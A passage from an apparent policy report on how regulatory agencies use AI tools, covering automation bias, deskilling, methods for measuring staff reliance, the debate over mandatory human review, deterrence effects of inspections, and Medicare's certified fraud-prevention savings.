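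The errors were not randomly assigned, and most were small. A score counted as wrong if it differed from the corrected score, which is itself only a prediction. The more important limit for other agencies is that these staff had heard the call, could open the family's records and had learned the job before the tool arrived. An inspector who sees only an AI summary of a file has none of the independent information that made these corrections possible.

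#### Judges

Bail judges also differ greatly in how well they override advice. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang) found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better. A policy of letting all staff override a tool, or none, would therefore be wrong for some of them.

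Advice can also change decisions without changing anyone's mind about the risk. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that recommendations of leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 50% in marginal cases, likely because judges can point to the recommendation if someone they release commits a violent crime. Inspectors have a similar incentive. An inspector who skips a restaurant that then poisons its customers can more easily explain the decision if the tool rated the restaurant low-risk. Managers who punish staff for wrongly overriding the tool, but never for wrongly agreeing with it, can expect staff to agree with it.

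### What medicine has measured

Medical researchers can measure the effects of AI advice more precisely than most inspectorates can, because doctors make many similar decisions and a laboratory or a panel of specialists can often establish the right answer.

#### Wrong advice

Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of scans correctly. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 20% among the least experienced and 45% among the most experienced.

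*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested whether explanations, a popular safeguard, help people catch a model's errors. In the experiment, 457 clinicians reviewed written cases of patients with breathing failure. Without AI, their accuracy was 73%. Advice from a deliberately biased model cut it to about 62%. Showing clinicians which parts of an X-ray had influenced the model did not significantly help. Before relying on explanations as a safeguard, an agency should therefore test whether they help its own staff catch errors.

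Inspectors may do better or worse than these doctors. They can usually open a cupboard or ask the manager a question, whereas the doctors had only the case in front of them. But an inspector who never visits a site because the tool rated it low-risk can't make these checks. The experiments also included far more wrong advice than a good tool gives in practice. This may have made participants suspicious, so a rare error could have a larger effect on a busy official.

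#### Loss of skill

People who use a tool for long enough may also get worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centres that had begun using AI to highlight suspicious growths on the screen.

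The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI, in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The Hospitalist reported that the centres decided at random which of the later examinations would use AI, so doctors could not have reserved the easier patients for examinations without it. But the comparison between the two periods was not randomised, and the patients, referrals and season all changed. Even the examinations with AI found adenomas in only about 25% of patients in the later period, a lower rate than before AI arrived. Part of the fall may therefore have had nothing to do with skill. Mori, one of the study's authors, told Scientific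 American that more studies are needed to confirm the effect, and the review found no other direct evidence of it.

The effect could also differ for beginners. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that trainees who learned with AI performed better in later colonoscopies, although the study compared only six doctors. A tool that points out what beginners overlook could teach them to notice it.

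If inspectors lost as much skill as was lost in the Polish study, an inspector who once caught 80% of violations would catch about 63%, so the agency would miss 37% instead of 20% whenever the tool was unavailable. Even with the tool running and inspectors checking every file it clears, the two together would miss 3.7% of violations instead of 2%. But inspectors need more skills than noticing things on a screen, and those who still examine most of each site unaided will keep practising. The risk is probably greatest in desk work, where an assistant can take over all the reading.

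#### Does the combination beat the better partner?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments from many fields. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. The combination tended to do best where people were better than the AI on their own, presumably because they could tell when to trust it.

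For an agency, the comparison with people alone is usually the relevant one, since that is how it works now. The comparison with the AI alone becomes relevant if human review is expensive and managers assume it makes decisions more accurate. The average covers experiments as different as spotting fake reviews and diagnosing disease, so it can't predict the result for food inspectors. But it is a good reason to test staff alone, the tool alone, and the two together.

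### Advice from language models

Unlike a risk score, which gives an official a number to accept or reject, a language model can give a fluent argument with details from the file, and this may make a wrong answer harder to recognise. Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 doctors, in Pakistan, had completed at least 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half received correct advice from ChatGPT on six cases, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of them. All were free to ignore the advice. Their average diagnostic score was about 85% with correct advice and 73% with the flawed advice.

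The experiment was small, but it suggests that a training course is not enough protection. It did not measure how the doctors performed without AI, so it can't show whether the advice did more good than harm.

Newer staff might never acquire the knowledge they need to check the tool. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly assigned 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant were not significantly faster, and they scored 50% on a later quiz, compared with 67% for the others. In the business-problem experiment described earlier, heavy users of AI did well without it only if they had also worked hard themselves. De-Arteaga and colleagues raised the same concern about child-welfare staff, who might have caught fewer wrong scores if they had started the job after the tool arrived.

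Current models make fewer mistakes than the ones in most of these studies, so an agency that adopts one now will probably get fewer wrong answers. Its staff may also check the answers less, since people are less vigilant with reliable systems. FDA staff caught the agency's assistant Elsa citing nonexistent studies soon after its launch, when many of them would have been looking for mistakes. They might be less likely to catch the same error after a year of accurate citations.

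### How an agency can measure reliance

The most informative method is to have officials record their own judgement before they see the tool's advice, and their final decision afterwards. For example, officials could do this for 400 files in which experts have already established whether there is a violation.

| First judgement | Tool's advice | Files | Final decision correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 290 | 290 |
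| Right | Wrong | 30 | 18 |
| Wrong | Right | 70 | 42 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 |

The tool's advice helped officials, who were right in 320 files (80%) before they saw it and in 350 (87.5%) afterwards. But the tool alone was right in 360 (90%). The gap comes from the files in the middle rows, where either the officials or the tool was right at first, but not both. When only the officials were right, they abandoned their correct answer in 12 of 30 files, which is automation bias. When only the tool was right, they rejected its correction in 28 of 70, which is under-reliance. Under-reliance caused more errors here, so a campaign warning staff not to trust the tool would probably have made the results worse.

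Staff who must commit to an answer before seeing the tool's advice have to read the file, so this method removes some of the complacency that the agency wants to measure. The method may be worth making permanent for that reason, if staff have enough time. To measure complacency, the agency should use the method on a random part of the workload and compare the results with normal practice.

#### Hiding the advice at random

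An agency can run the tool on every file but show officials its advice for only a random half. Experts then check a sample from both halves. The files without advice show how well officials do alone, and the difference between the halves is the effect of the advice, including any complacency it causes. The agency should report results separately for files where the tool was right and files where it was wrong, since a small average gain can hide a large loss on the files where it was wrong. The planned Clean Air Act trial could allow a similar comparison.

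If the same official handles files with and without the tool's advice, habits can carry over. Someone who has skimmed 20 files with advice may skim the next one without it. Assigning advice by week or by team, rather than by file, reduces this problem but requires more files.

#### Planting errors in the advice

The seeded tests in the previous section measured what a whole system misses. To test the reviewers' vigilance alone, the agency can take files with known violations, change the tool's output from "flagged" to "clear", and see who notices. The joint miss rate then has a simpler form:

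joint miss rate = tool's miss rate × (1 − share of the tool's misses that reviewers catch)

If reviewers catch 8 of 100 planted errors, the tool and reviewers together still miss about 92% of what the tool misses alone, as in the example with complacent reviewers. The 95% confidence interval for the catch rate is about 4% to 15%, narrow enough to show that the review adds little. The planted errors should resemble the tool's real ones and include false accusations as well as omissions, since false accusations harm firms.

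If one file in five contains a planted error, reviewers will soon become more alert than usual, and the measured catch rate will be higher than normal. Planting an error in one file in several hundred is more realistic but yields results slowly. An agency could accept some distortion because regular planted errors give staff a reason to keep looking. It has to tell staff that it runs these tests, reveal each planted error promptly and prevent any of them from affecting a real firm.

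#### Periods without the tool

To detect a loss of skill, an agency needs to test its staff without the tool before they start using it and at intervals afterwards. It can pick tool-free days at random and give staff standard test files with known answers, which avoids the changing mix of patients that complicates the Polish study. A group that has not yet received the tool should take the same tests, in case results change for other reasons.

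A small test can miss a serious decline. Detecting a fall from 80% to 70% in the share of violations found takes about 290 violations in each period, by the sample-size formula in the section on field trials. Ten inspectors could provide that with 29 violations each. If scores vary widely between inspectors, the agency will need more inspectors, not just more files.

#### Logging overrides and checking them

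A log should record when an official rejects the tool's advice, why, and what they did instead, but it is of little use unless someone checks whether the official was right. Suppose the invented agency's targeting tool selects 1,000 sites. Officials skip 200 of them and visit 200 that the tool did not select, where they find 48 violators (24%). The agency then inspects 50 of the skipped sites, chosen at random. If 8 are in violation (16%), officials probably found about 16 more violators by overriding the tool than they would have by following it. If 20 are (40%), they probably found about 32 fewer.

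A result of 16% from only 50 inspections has a confidence interval from about 8% to 29%, so the agency should pool several years of results before it judges individual officials. It would then be worth finding out who overrides the tool well and what they know, given how much the bail judges differed. The agency also needs to check a sample of the cases where officials agreed with the tool, because a log of disagreements will never include errors that both made.

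#### Why agreement and time are weak measures

Agencies often report how often officials agree with a tool because the software records it automatically, but the agreement rate doesn't show whether officials reviewed the advice carefully. In the table above, officials ended up agreeing with the tool in 354 of the 400 files, or 88.5%. The rate would have been the same if they had rejected good advice more often and kept none of their own correct answers where the tool was wrong, but only 78.5% of final decisions would have been correct. It would also have been the same if they had resisted all 30 pieces of wrong advice that contradicted them and accepted 54 of the 70 useful corrections, in which case 93.5% of final decisions would have been correct.

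A low agreement rate is no more informative, because officials could be catching the tool's mistakes or ignoring the tool, as many of the restaurant inspectors did.

Time spent on each file has similar faults as a measure. A reviewer can leave a file open during lunch, or spend ten minutes reading the tool's summary and none reading the evidence. An expert may also need only a minute to see that a simple file is in order. Managers can still use very short times to decide where to plant errors or recheck files, because nobody can review a 60-page safety report in 20 seconds. Long times, however, are not evidence that the review works.

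### The dispute over requiring human review

Many laws and policies let governments use algorithms only if a person oversees them. Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and argued that they do not protect people from the algorithms' errors. According to Green, the overseers are mostly unable to do what the policies expect, because they defer to bad advice, override good advice and cannot reliably tell the two apart. He also argued that requiring oversight does harm, because it makes a flawed tool seem safe enough to adopt and shifts the blame for its mistakes from the agency and the vendor to the official who approved them.

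Green proposes that an agency first justify using an algorithm for the task at all, then produce evidence that its staff can oversee it as the policy assumes. The public and its representatives should be able to review that case before the agency adopts the tool. Green does not conclude that agencies should remove the staff who oversee algorithms.

The child-welfare study is the best evidence from real government work that human review can help. Staff caught serious errors, whereas a fully automated system would have acted on every wrong score. De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that people with the autonomy to contradict a tool can guard against its failures, and that designers should make errors easier to spot. Technical faults like the one in Allegheny County will keep happening, and even a reviewer who catches few ordinary errors might notice when scores stop making sense.

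Human review also has purposes besides accuracy. A firm that faces a fine can explain its circumstances to an official, who can decide that the breach was trivial or that the rule should not apply. Someone also has to answer for the decision in court. These are good reasons to keep a person involved even if the error rate stays the same. But they don't support the claim that the person makes the tool safe, and an official who hasn't read the file can't do any of these things well.

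The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Staff in Allegheny County had independent information, experience from before the tool and the authority to disagree with it. Green objects to policies that assume such conditions without checking for them. On the evidence so far, Green is right that the burden of proof should fall on the agency. The European Union's AI Act partly addresses this by requiring that people who oversee high-risk systems can understand the systems' limits, remain aware of automation bias and override the output. But awareness is a weak safeguard, as the trained doctors in Pakistan showed. An agency that says an official reviews every AI finding should be able to report what share of planted errors those officials catch.

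## Whether better detection leads to better compliance

An agency can choose the right sites, find most of the violations there and check its tool's advice carefully, and the public may still suffer as much pollution or as many injuries as before. Detection helps only if the agency gets violations corrected, or if firms commit fewer because they expect it to catch them. The number of violations found can't show whether either has happened, because it depends on two things that may change together:

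violations found = violations that exist × share that the agency finds

In the invented agency, officials found 220 of 800 violators and the targeting tool found 400. The table adds some ways firms might behave.

| What happens | Violators | Share found | Violators found |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 800 | 27.5% | 220 |
| Tool, and firms don't respond | 800 | 50% | 400 |
| Tool, and many firms start to comply | 440 | 50% | 220 |
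| Tool, and most firms start to comply | 300 | 50% | 150 |
| No tool, and compliance gets worse | 1,200 | 27.5% | 330 |

In the third row, the tool has cut non-compliance by almost half, but the agency finds the same number of violators as before. In the last row, the number it finds rises by 50% only because more firms are breaking the law. An agency that judges its staff by violations found would reward them for the results in the last row and punish them for those in the fourth.

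Auditing a random sample every year gives an estimate of how many violators exist. But the estimates can be compared across years only if inspectors keep applying the same standard, and in King County they became more lenient when restaurants began to display their ratings. It is therefore better to measure the harm that the rules are meant to prevent, using data that don't come from the inspections.

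| Outcome | Who can measure it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries at work | Employers' logs, insurers | An inspection may change what employers record |
| Emissions | Air and water monitors, satellites | Hard to trace to one site |
| Food-borne illness | Hospitals, laboratories | Many patients never see a doctor |
| Tax later paid | The tax agency's payment records | Incomes also change for other reasons |
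| Forest cleared | Yearly satellite maps | May miss other damage, such as fire |
| Illegal sales | Undercover shoppers | Costly, and shoppers can't see total sales |

### Predicting risk and predicting the effect of an inspection

Most targeting tools predict which sites are likeliest to be in violation or to cause harm. An agency that wants to reduce harm needs to know something else, which is how much difference a visit would make:

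effect of an inspection = harm expected without it − harm expected with it

Suppose that, without an inspection, a foundry will have 20 serious injuries over the next five years and a warehouse will have 12. The foundry's managers already know about its hazards and will do little about them, so an inspection would prevent only one injury. The warehouse's managers haven't noticed that their conveyor belts lack guards. If an inspector told them, they would install guards at once, which would prevent four injuries. A tool that ranks sites by risk would rank the foundry first, even though inspecting the warehouse would prevent three more injuries.

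Nobody can observe the same warehouse both with and without an inspection, so analysts have to estimate the inspection's effect by comparing groups of similar sites. They can do this reliably if a lottery determined which sites the inspectors visited.

#### The lottery in US workplace inspections

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces workplace safety rules, held such a lottery for practical reasons. Each year from 1999 to 2014, it listed the workplaces with the highest injury rates. If a local office could not visit all of them, it entered the number it could visit, and software picked that many at random. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) used the lists from 2001 to 2010 in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*. Their sample has 16,141 entries, each a workplace on one year's list, and the lottery selected 6,977 of them.

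They estimate that an inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries, meaning those that required days off work, over five years, a fall of 9%. The raw difference between workplaces selected by the lottery and those not selected was smaller, at about 4%, partly because inspectors reached only 78% of the selected workplaces within the five years and also visited 28% of the others. Dividing the raw difference by this gap of 50 percentage points gives about 8%, close to the published figure.

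Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organisation that supported the study, is more cautious and calls the result of the researchers' pre-planned analysis highly suggestive but not yet strong evidence. In that analysis, which covered four years instead of five, selected workplaces had 3% fewer serious injuries, with a p-value of 0.07. It is reasonable to believe that the inspections prevented injuries, but the published 9% figure is less certain than it appears on its own.

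Employers reported the injuries themselves, which could bias the result in either direction. An inspector who criticises a firm's records may prompt it to log more injuries, which would make a useful visit look harmful, while a firm that fears another visit may log fewer. When Johnson and colleagues excluded every workplace that OSHA had ever cited for poor record-keeping, the estimated effect grew slightly. OSHA also checks a random sample of employers' reports against their logs, but this can't reveal injuries that workers never mentioned to their employer.

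#### Which workplaces OSHA should have chosen

The researchers then used machine learning to estimate what OSHA could have achieved with the same number of inspections. Inspecting the workplaces where a visit would prevent the most injuries could have averted up to twice as many injuries as OSHA's own method. Inspecting those with the most predicted injuries would have averted nearly as many. *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, published in The Regulatory Review, puts the potential gain at up to 16,000 fewer injured workers over the decade, worth nearly $1 billion. OSHA never tried either method, so these figures are projections from the lottery's results.

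OSHA's method had two weaknesses that could be fixed without machine learning. Its injury rates were two years old, so a workplace that had one unlucky year could be back to normal when the inspector arrived. It also ranked workplaces by injuries per 100 workers instead of by total injuries. A workplace with 50 workers and a rate of 12 has 6 injuries a year, while one with 1,000 workers and a rate of 7 has 70. If an inspection prevents 9% of injuries at both, it prevents about half an injury a year at the first and six at the second. OSHA's offices had to finish the list of workplaces with the highest rates before starting on the next list. Some of the projected gain may therefore come from predicting the number of injuries instead of the rate, and a simple count of recent injuries might also achieve that part of the gain.

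Choosing workplaces by the predicted effect of a visit did hardly better than choosing them by predicted injuries. In a test on the lists from 2007 to 2010, it did slightly worse, though the difference is well within the margin of error. Selection for inspection averted 0.8 to 1.0 serious injuries a year at the workplaces with the most predicted injuries, depending on the data used to train the model, and 0.6 to 0.7 at those with the largest predicted effect.

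A likely reason is that effects are much harder to predict than injuries. The injury model could be trained on what happened at each uninspected workplace, and its predictions accounted for about 68% of the variation in injuries. The effect model couldn't be trained this way because nobody can observe an inspection's effect at a single workplace. An agency that has never held a lottery can therefore reasonably start by ranking sites by expected harm, as long as the worst sites respond to inspections about as well as others.

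#### Tax audits in Pakistan

In tax enforcement, choosing the audits that recover the most money at once can be a mistake. Lacoste and Farooq (2026), in *Optimal Audit Targeting with Machine Learning*, used income-tax returns from Pakistan, which had chosen its audits entirely at random in some years. For each taxpayer they estimated three effects:

net gain from an audit = tax recovered at once + change in tax paid later − cost of the audit

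Two hypothetical audits each cost 150,000 rupees. The first recovers 300,000 but has no effect on what the taxpayer declares afterwards, for a net gain of 150,000. The second recovers only 100,000, but the taxpayer pays an extra 400,000 over the following years, for a net gain of 350,000. A tool trained on the money recovered would choose the first audit.

Lacoste and Farooq calculate that Pakistan's actual programme lost almost 173,000 rupees (about $1,700) per audit, while their best method would gain 285,000 (about $2,800). They also find that targeting long-run deterrence works better than targeting immediate recovery. The gain is a projection, and as the trial in Senegal showed, officials may not carry out an algorithm's audits as planned.

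By contrast, *A Bird in the Hand*, by Best, Shah and Waseem, found that random audits of value added tax in the same country had no detectable effect on any of more than ten measures of firms' later behaviour. Almost a third of firms evaded the tax, and the evaders hid over 40% on average. An earlier summary by Best reported that the authorities had recovered only 22% of the unpaid tax they detected, which might explain why firms were not afraid of another audit. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because they cover different taxes, and some taxpayers can respond strongly even when the average effect is near zero. But an agency can't assume that a tool which detects more evasion will make people pay more later.

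### Why doubling inspections did little in India

An agency that saves staff time with AI may use it for more inspections. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports on an Indian environmental regulator that doubled the inspection rate at industrial plants chosen by lottery. Compliance with pollution standards rose only slightly.

The researchers blame poor targeting. The random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits the regulator chose itself, and the regulator was already watching those plants closely. It inspected half of all plants less than once a year, but might make ten visits to the ones it expected to be dirtiest.

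Suppose a regulator visits 10 heavy polluters ten times each a year and 90 other plants once each, making 190 visits in all. If it doubles the total by adding 190 visits to plants chosen at random, only about 19 of the new visits go to the heavy polluters, so each gets about 12 visits instead of 10.

Using a model built on the experiment's results, Duflo and colleagues estimated that the visits the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits would. They judged the officials' information on pollution to be poor, and thought better monitoring would reduce emissions. But even with poor information, the officials did much better than random selection, so random audit samples are unlikely to reduce much harm directly.

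### Monitoring technology in Brazil

#### Satellite alerts in the Amazon

Brazil has used satellite images since 2004 to alert its environmental agency to new clearings in the Amazon, where almost all deforestation is illegal. In *Essays in Public Economics*, Ferreira (2022) examined whether these alerts saved any forest between 2011 and 2020. Ferreira could do this because a separate project maps all deforestation every year, with or without an alert or inspection.

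For the alerts to work, they had to be accurate, the agency had to act on them, and farmers had to respond. Ferreira tested each step. The alerts detected a growing share of clearings over the decade, with relatively few false alarms. When the agency received one, the chance of an inspection almost doubled. Fire alerts barely changed that chance, which suggests the agency was responding to the deforestation alerts in particular.

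Ferreira used cloud cover to test whether farmers responded to the threat of inspection. Satellites can't see clearings through clouds, so cloudy areas get fewer alerts and fines. These areas also lost more forest. The method assumes that clouds affect clearing only by making an inspection less likely. That is plausible but open to question, since cloudy places also tend to be wetter, which could affect farming. Ferreira also studied the effect of inspections on the inspected areas themselves by comparing areas over time, and found that inspected areas were 10% less likely to have any deforestation even three years later.

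Ferreira estimates that raising the chance of inspection by one percentage point saves almost 150 square kilometres of forest a year, about 2% of what Brazil usually loses. The alerts raised that chance by three points, so they saved about 450 square kilometres a year. Ferreira also reports that 1,000 square kilometres were saved over the decade, which doesn't fit with 450 a year, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size.

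Farmers also used fire more intensively to clear land where inspections were more likely, possibly to avoid punishment. Fire releases greenhouse gases and can spread into forest that nobody meant to clear, so an evaluation that measured only the area cleared would miss part of the harm.

#### Supervisory software at the central bank

Since late 2010, Brazil's central bank has used software to look for early signs of trouble in the reports that banks and other lenders submit. The software compares each lender with its past and with similar lenders, and checks whether the lender's figures are consistent. A warning can lead to anything from an email to a visit. Degryse, Huylebroek and Van Doornik (2025), in *The Disciplining Effect of Bank Supervision*, studied 1,285 lenders. Supervisors had contacted 204 of them after a warning. Van Doornik works at the central bank.

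In the two years after a contact, the problem loans that these lenders reported rose by about 20% compared with other lenders. They also lowered their ratings of their weakest borrowers, to levels closer to other banks' ratings of the same firms. The lenders had apparently been hiding or underestimating bad loans and started reporting them more honestly, so the increase does not necessarily mean that supervision made them riskier.

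The lenders that supervisors contacted also cut credit by 5% to borrowers who were behind on payments, and charged them higher interest, compared with their lending to sounder firms. As a result, the weaker borrowers' employment and revenue fell by about 1%. Other lenders in the same municipality, which the supervisors had not contacted, also reported more problem loans, probably because they expected closer scrutiny.

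The lenders that the software flagged were larger and less profitable than the rest. But Degryse and colleagues found that the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand, and got similar results when they compared only lenders that resembled each other. It is therefore fairly likely that the contacts caused the changes. It is less clear how much the software contributed, since supervisors might have noticed some of the same problems without it, and an email from a supervisor might have the same effect whatever prompted it.

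### How firms adapt

Firms can respond to a tool by complying, or by learning what triggers a flag and avoiding it. If a tax agency's model flags any restaurant whose expenses exceed 70% of its sales, accountants will eventually notice that clients who report 69% don't get audited. In Ecuador, when the tax authority got better information about firms' revenue, firms reported more revenue but also claimed higher costs, so their total tax hardly changed (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017). Such behaviour also makes a model drift, because the patterns it learned no longer identify violators.

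#### Hidden fish in Chile

The best evidence on adaptation comes from an experiment without AI, described in *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022). Chile bans the sale of hake, an overfished species, every September. During the 2015 ban, the fisheries agency sent inspectors to street markets chosen by lottery. Vendors caught with fresh hake faced a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings. The researchers sent undercover shoppers to try to buy hake, including fish that was not on display, rather than rely on the inspectors' records.

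Inspections cut the share of stalls openly selling fresh hake by 18 percentage points. But some vendors had moved the fish to a cooler behind the counter, and others put it on ice and said it had been frozen since August, which inspectors tended to accept. With these sales included, the drop was only 13 points and no longer statistically significant. Towards the end of the month, nearly 70% of the stalls still selling hake in inspected areas were hiding it or passing it off as frozen.

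Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak explain this with a simple model. Vendors learn from each inspection that visits are likely, which discourages selling, but they also learn what inspectors overlook, which makes selling safer. Suppose a vendor earns $10 a day from hake and has a 10% chance of a visit. If the vendor sells openly, fines average $20 a day, so selling loses money. Once the vendor has learned to hide the fish well enough to escape 60% of fines, the average falls to $8 a day, and selling is profitable again even if hiding the fish costs $1.

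The experiment also varied the inspection schedule. Unpredictable inspections cut all hake sales by 19 points, while predictable ones cut them by 6, which was not distinguishable from zero. Vendors on a predictable schedule sold more at the markets and on the days that inspectors did not cover. Two visits a week seemed to reduce sales less than one (7 points against 16), perhaps because vendors learned faster, but this difference could easily be due to chance. In the model, frequent visits become more effective in the long run, so the result is not a good reason to cut inspections permanently.

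A cheaper alternative, telling consumers about the ban through letters, flyers and posters, did about as well. Where the government did this, hake sales of all kinds fell by 13 points, and vendors had no reason to hide fish from inspectors. According to J-PAL's *Protecting Fisheries through Enforcement and Information Campaigns in Chile*, the government has since expanded these campaigns and made its inspections less predictable.

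#### Sites that expect no visit

A targeting tool can be predictable, like a fixed schedule. If it gives small bakeries low scores year after year, bakers may conclude that no inspector will come. In the invented agency, an estimated 93 of the 7,000 low-scoring sites are in violation, or 1.3%. If that rate rose to 4%, there would be 187 more violators, which is more than the 180 additional violators that the tool finds compared with officials.

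*Predictive Enforcement* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2024) shows in a theoretical model that a predictive system that ignores how enforcement shapes its data can sometimes do as badly as one that uses no data. In the model in *Dynamic Monitoring* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2026), a regulator's need to keep gathering data gives it a reason to keep monitoring, which reduces violations. Random inspections could therefore deter firms as well as measure what the agency misses.

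Inspecting a few sites at random may not deter much on its own, though. If the agency inspects 100 of its 9,000 unflagged sites at random each year, each has about a 1% chance of a visit. If the fine is $50,000, a firm that breaks the rules would pay about $500 a year on average, which won't deter it if breaking them saves $3,000 a year. A 10% chance would deter it, because the average fine would rise to $5,000 a year.

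Firms also have to notice a threat before they can respond to it. Workplaces just above OSHA's cut-off were about 30 percentage points more likely to be inspected than those just below it. Yet among workplaces that were not inspected, injuries were about the same on both sides of the cut-off, and the most precise comparison makes a fall of more than about 5% unlikely. Firms also did not seem to adjust their reported injuries to stay below the cut-off. This is good evidence that firms did not respond to the higher risk of inspection, but they could hardly have known about it, because OSHA told workplaces they were on the list only when an inspector arrived, and the cut-off usually changed from year to year. Firms may behave differently if an agency publishes its scoring rules or if they work out the rules themselves.

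#### When better monitoring only adds work

Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026), in *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, use a mathematical model to study what happens when a firm can change a violation after the regulator catches it. For example, a company might replace a banned sales trick with a slightly different one. In the model, one regulator commits to a detection technology, and one firm decides whether to do something harmful. If the regulator detects and punishes the harmful practice, the firm can pay to redesign it, and the regulator has to detect the new version from scratch. The model also limits how severe the penalty can be.

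Under these assumptions, the firm may comply from the start, cause harm until the regulator catches it and then stop, or keep redesigning the violation. Better monitoring can make a persistent offender stop, but only if the regulator's investment passes a threshold. Below that threshold, the regulator catches more versions of the violation and has more work to do, but the total harm may not fall.

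As a simplified example, suppose a harmful practice earns a firm $10,000 a month, a redesign costs $30,000, and the fine for each new version is $20,000. Redesigning is profitable if the new version lasts more than five months before the regulator detects it. If AI cuts the time to detection from twelve months to six, the firm still redesigns. The regulator has two cases a year instead of one, and the harm continues all year. If AI cuts the time to four months, the firm gives up the practice once it is caught.

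The firm can also use AI. If AI lowers the cost of a redesign to $10,000, a new version has to last only three months to be worthwhile, so detection in four months is no longer fast enough. Jin and colleagues similarly find that the regulator's threshold rises when the firm adopts AI. They also find that if people must review every flag and have little time, false alarms matter as much as the intensity of detection.

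Nobody has yet tested the model on a real regulator, and an agency can't use it to find its own threshold. It also leaves out the possibility that punishing one firm deters others. The idea fits online fraud or misleading advertising better than a factory's drains, which are expensive to rebuild. Still, an agency may be below the threshold if its records keep showing new variants of the same offence at the same firms while complaints or losses stay level.

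### Designing trials that capture deterrence

A trial that ends too soon will measure detection but not how firms respond to it. By the end of the first calendar year, inspectors had reached only 18% of the workplaces OSHA selected, so a one-year study would have found almost no effect on injuries. A short trial can also make a tool look more effective than it is. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak cite a scheme to monitor nurses in India that worked well at first but had no effect after 18 months because health officials undermined it. An agency should keep measuring until firms have been through several rounds of inspection, and report results separately for each period so that readers can see whether the effect fades.

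The agency should also randomise whole areas or sectors, because firms learn from their neighbours. Suppose a district has 100 firms with 10 injuries each, and inspectors visit 20 of them. Injuries fall by 10% at the visited firms, which is 20 fewer injuries, and by 3% at the other 80, which have heard about the inspections, which is 24 fewer. The inspections therefore prevent 44 injuries. An evaluator who compares the two groups within the district would find a gap of only 7 percentage points and estimate that the inspections prevented 14 injuries, missing more than two-thirds of the benefit. Comparing the whole district with similar districts that don't have the tool would capture the full effect, although randomising districts requires a much larger trial, as the section on field trials explained.

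Even districts can affect one another. In Chile, 4% of vendors in uninspected markets within 10 kilometres of an inspected group of markets hid or "froze" their hake, while none did so in markets further away. If offenders move to places without the tool, compliance in the comparison areas falls and the tool looks better than it is. If firms in those areas become more careful because they expect the tool to arrive soon, it looks worse than it is. Leaving a gap between the areas with the tool and the comparison areas reduces both problems.

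Finally, the agency needs to measure compliance at firms that inspectors never visit. In districts with the tool, these are firms it scored low, while in other districts they are firms officials passed over, so the two groups may differ from the start. The agency can avoid this problem by running the tool everywhere but showing staff the scores in only half the districts. It can then compare low-scoring firms in both halves, using outside data such as insurance claims or a random audit sample. If 4% of low-scoring firms are in violation where inspectors use the tool and only 2% are where they don't, the tool is probably weakening deterrence at these firms by steering inspectors away from them.

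## Checking an agency's claims and deciding whether to keep a tool

Most published figures on what an AI tool has achieved come from the agency that bought it or the company that sold it, and both have reasons to want the figures to be high. One remedy is to have an outsider check the figures before anyone relies on them. The US Congress tried this with Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people.

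### Medicare's certified savings

The Fraud Prevention System has screened Medicare claims since mid-2011. It uses rules and predictive models to look for suspicious billing and passes leads to investigators. The Small Business Jobs Act of 2010 required the system. It also required the Department of Health and Human Services to report its savings for each of the first three years, and the department's inspector general to certify them.

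For the first year, the department reported savings of $115.4 million, or about $3 for every dollar spent. The inspector general could not certify these savings because the department had left out some figures the law required and had based others on assumptions that the inspector general considered invalid. The system may well have saved money that year, but nobody outside the department could confirm how much.

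Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as a saving. Suppose an investigator finds that Medicare has overpaid a supplier by $10 million. The identified saving is $10 million, but the supplier wins back $2 million on appeal and then goes bankrupt, and Medicare collects only $3 million. If Medicare also bars the supplier from billing, it avoids future payments, but it can only estimate how large they would have been. For later years, the department therefore also reported an adjusted figure that allowed for money it was unlikely to recover or keep. The inspector general certified the adjusted savings.

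| Period | Savings identified | Return per dollar | Adjusted savings certified | Return per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2011 to June 2012 | $115.4m | about $3 | none | none |
| July 2012 to June 2013 | $210.7m | about $5 | $54.2m | $1.34 |
| 2014 | $454m | about $10 | $133.2m | $2.84 |

The adjustment removed about 74% of the identified savings in the second year and 71% in 2014. The system still covered its costs in both years, but by much less than in the unadjusted figures.

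#### What investigators would have found anyway

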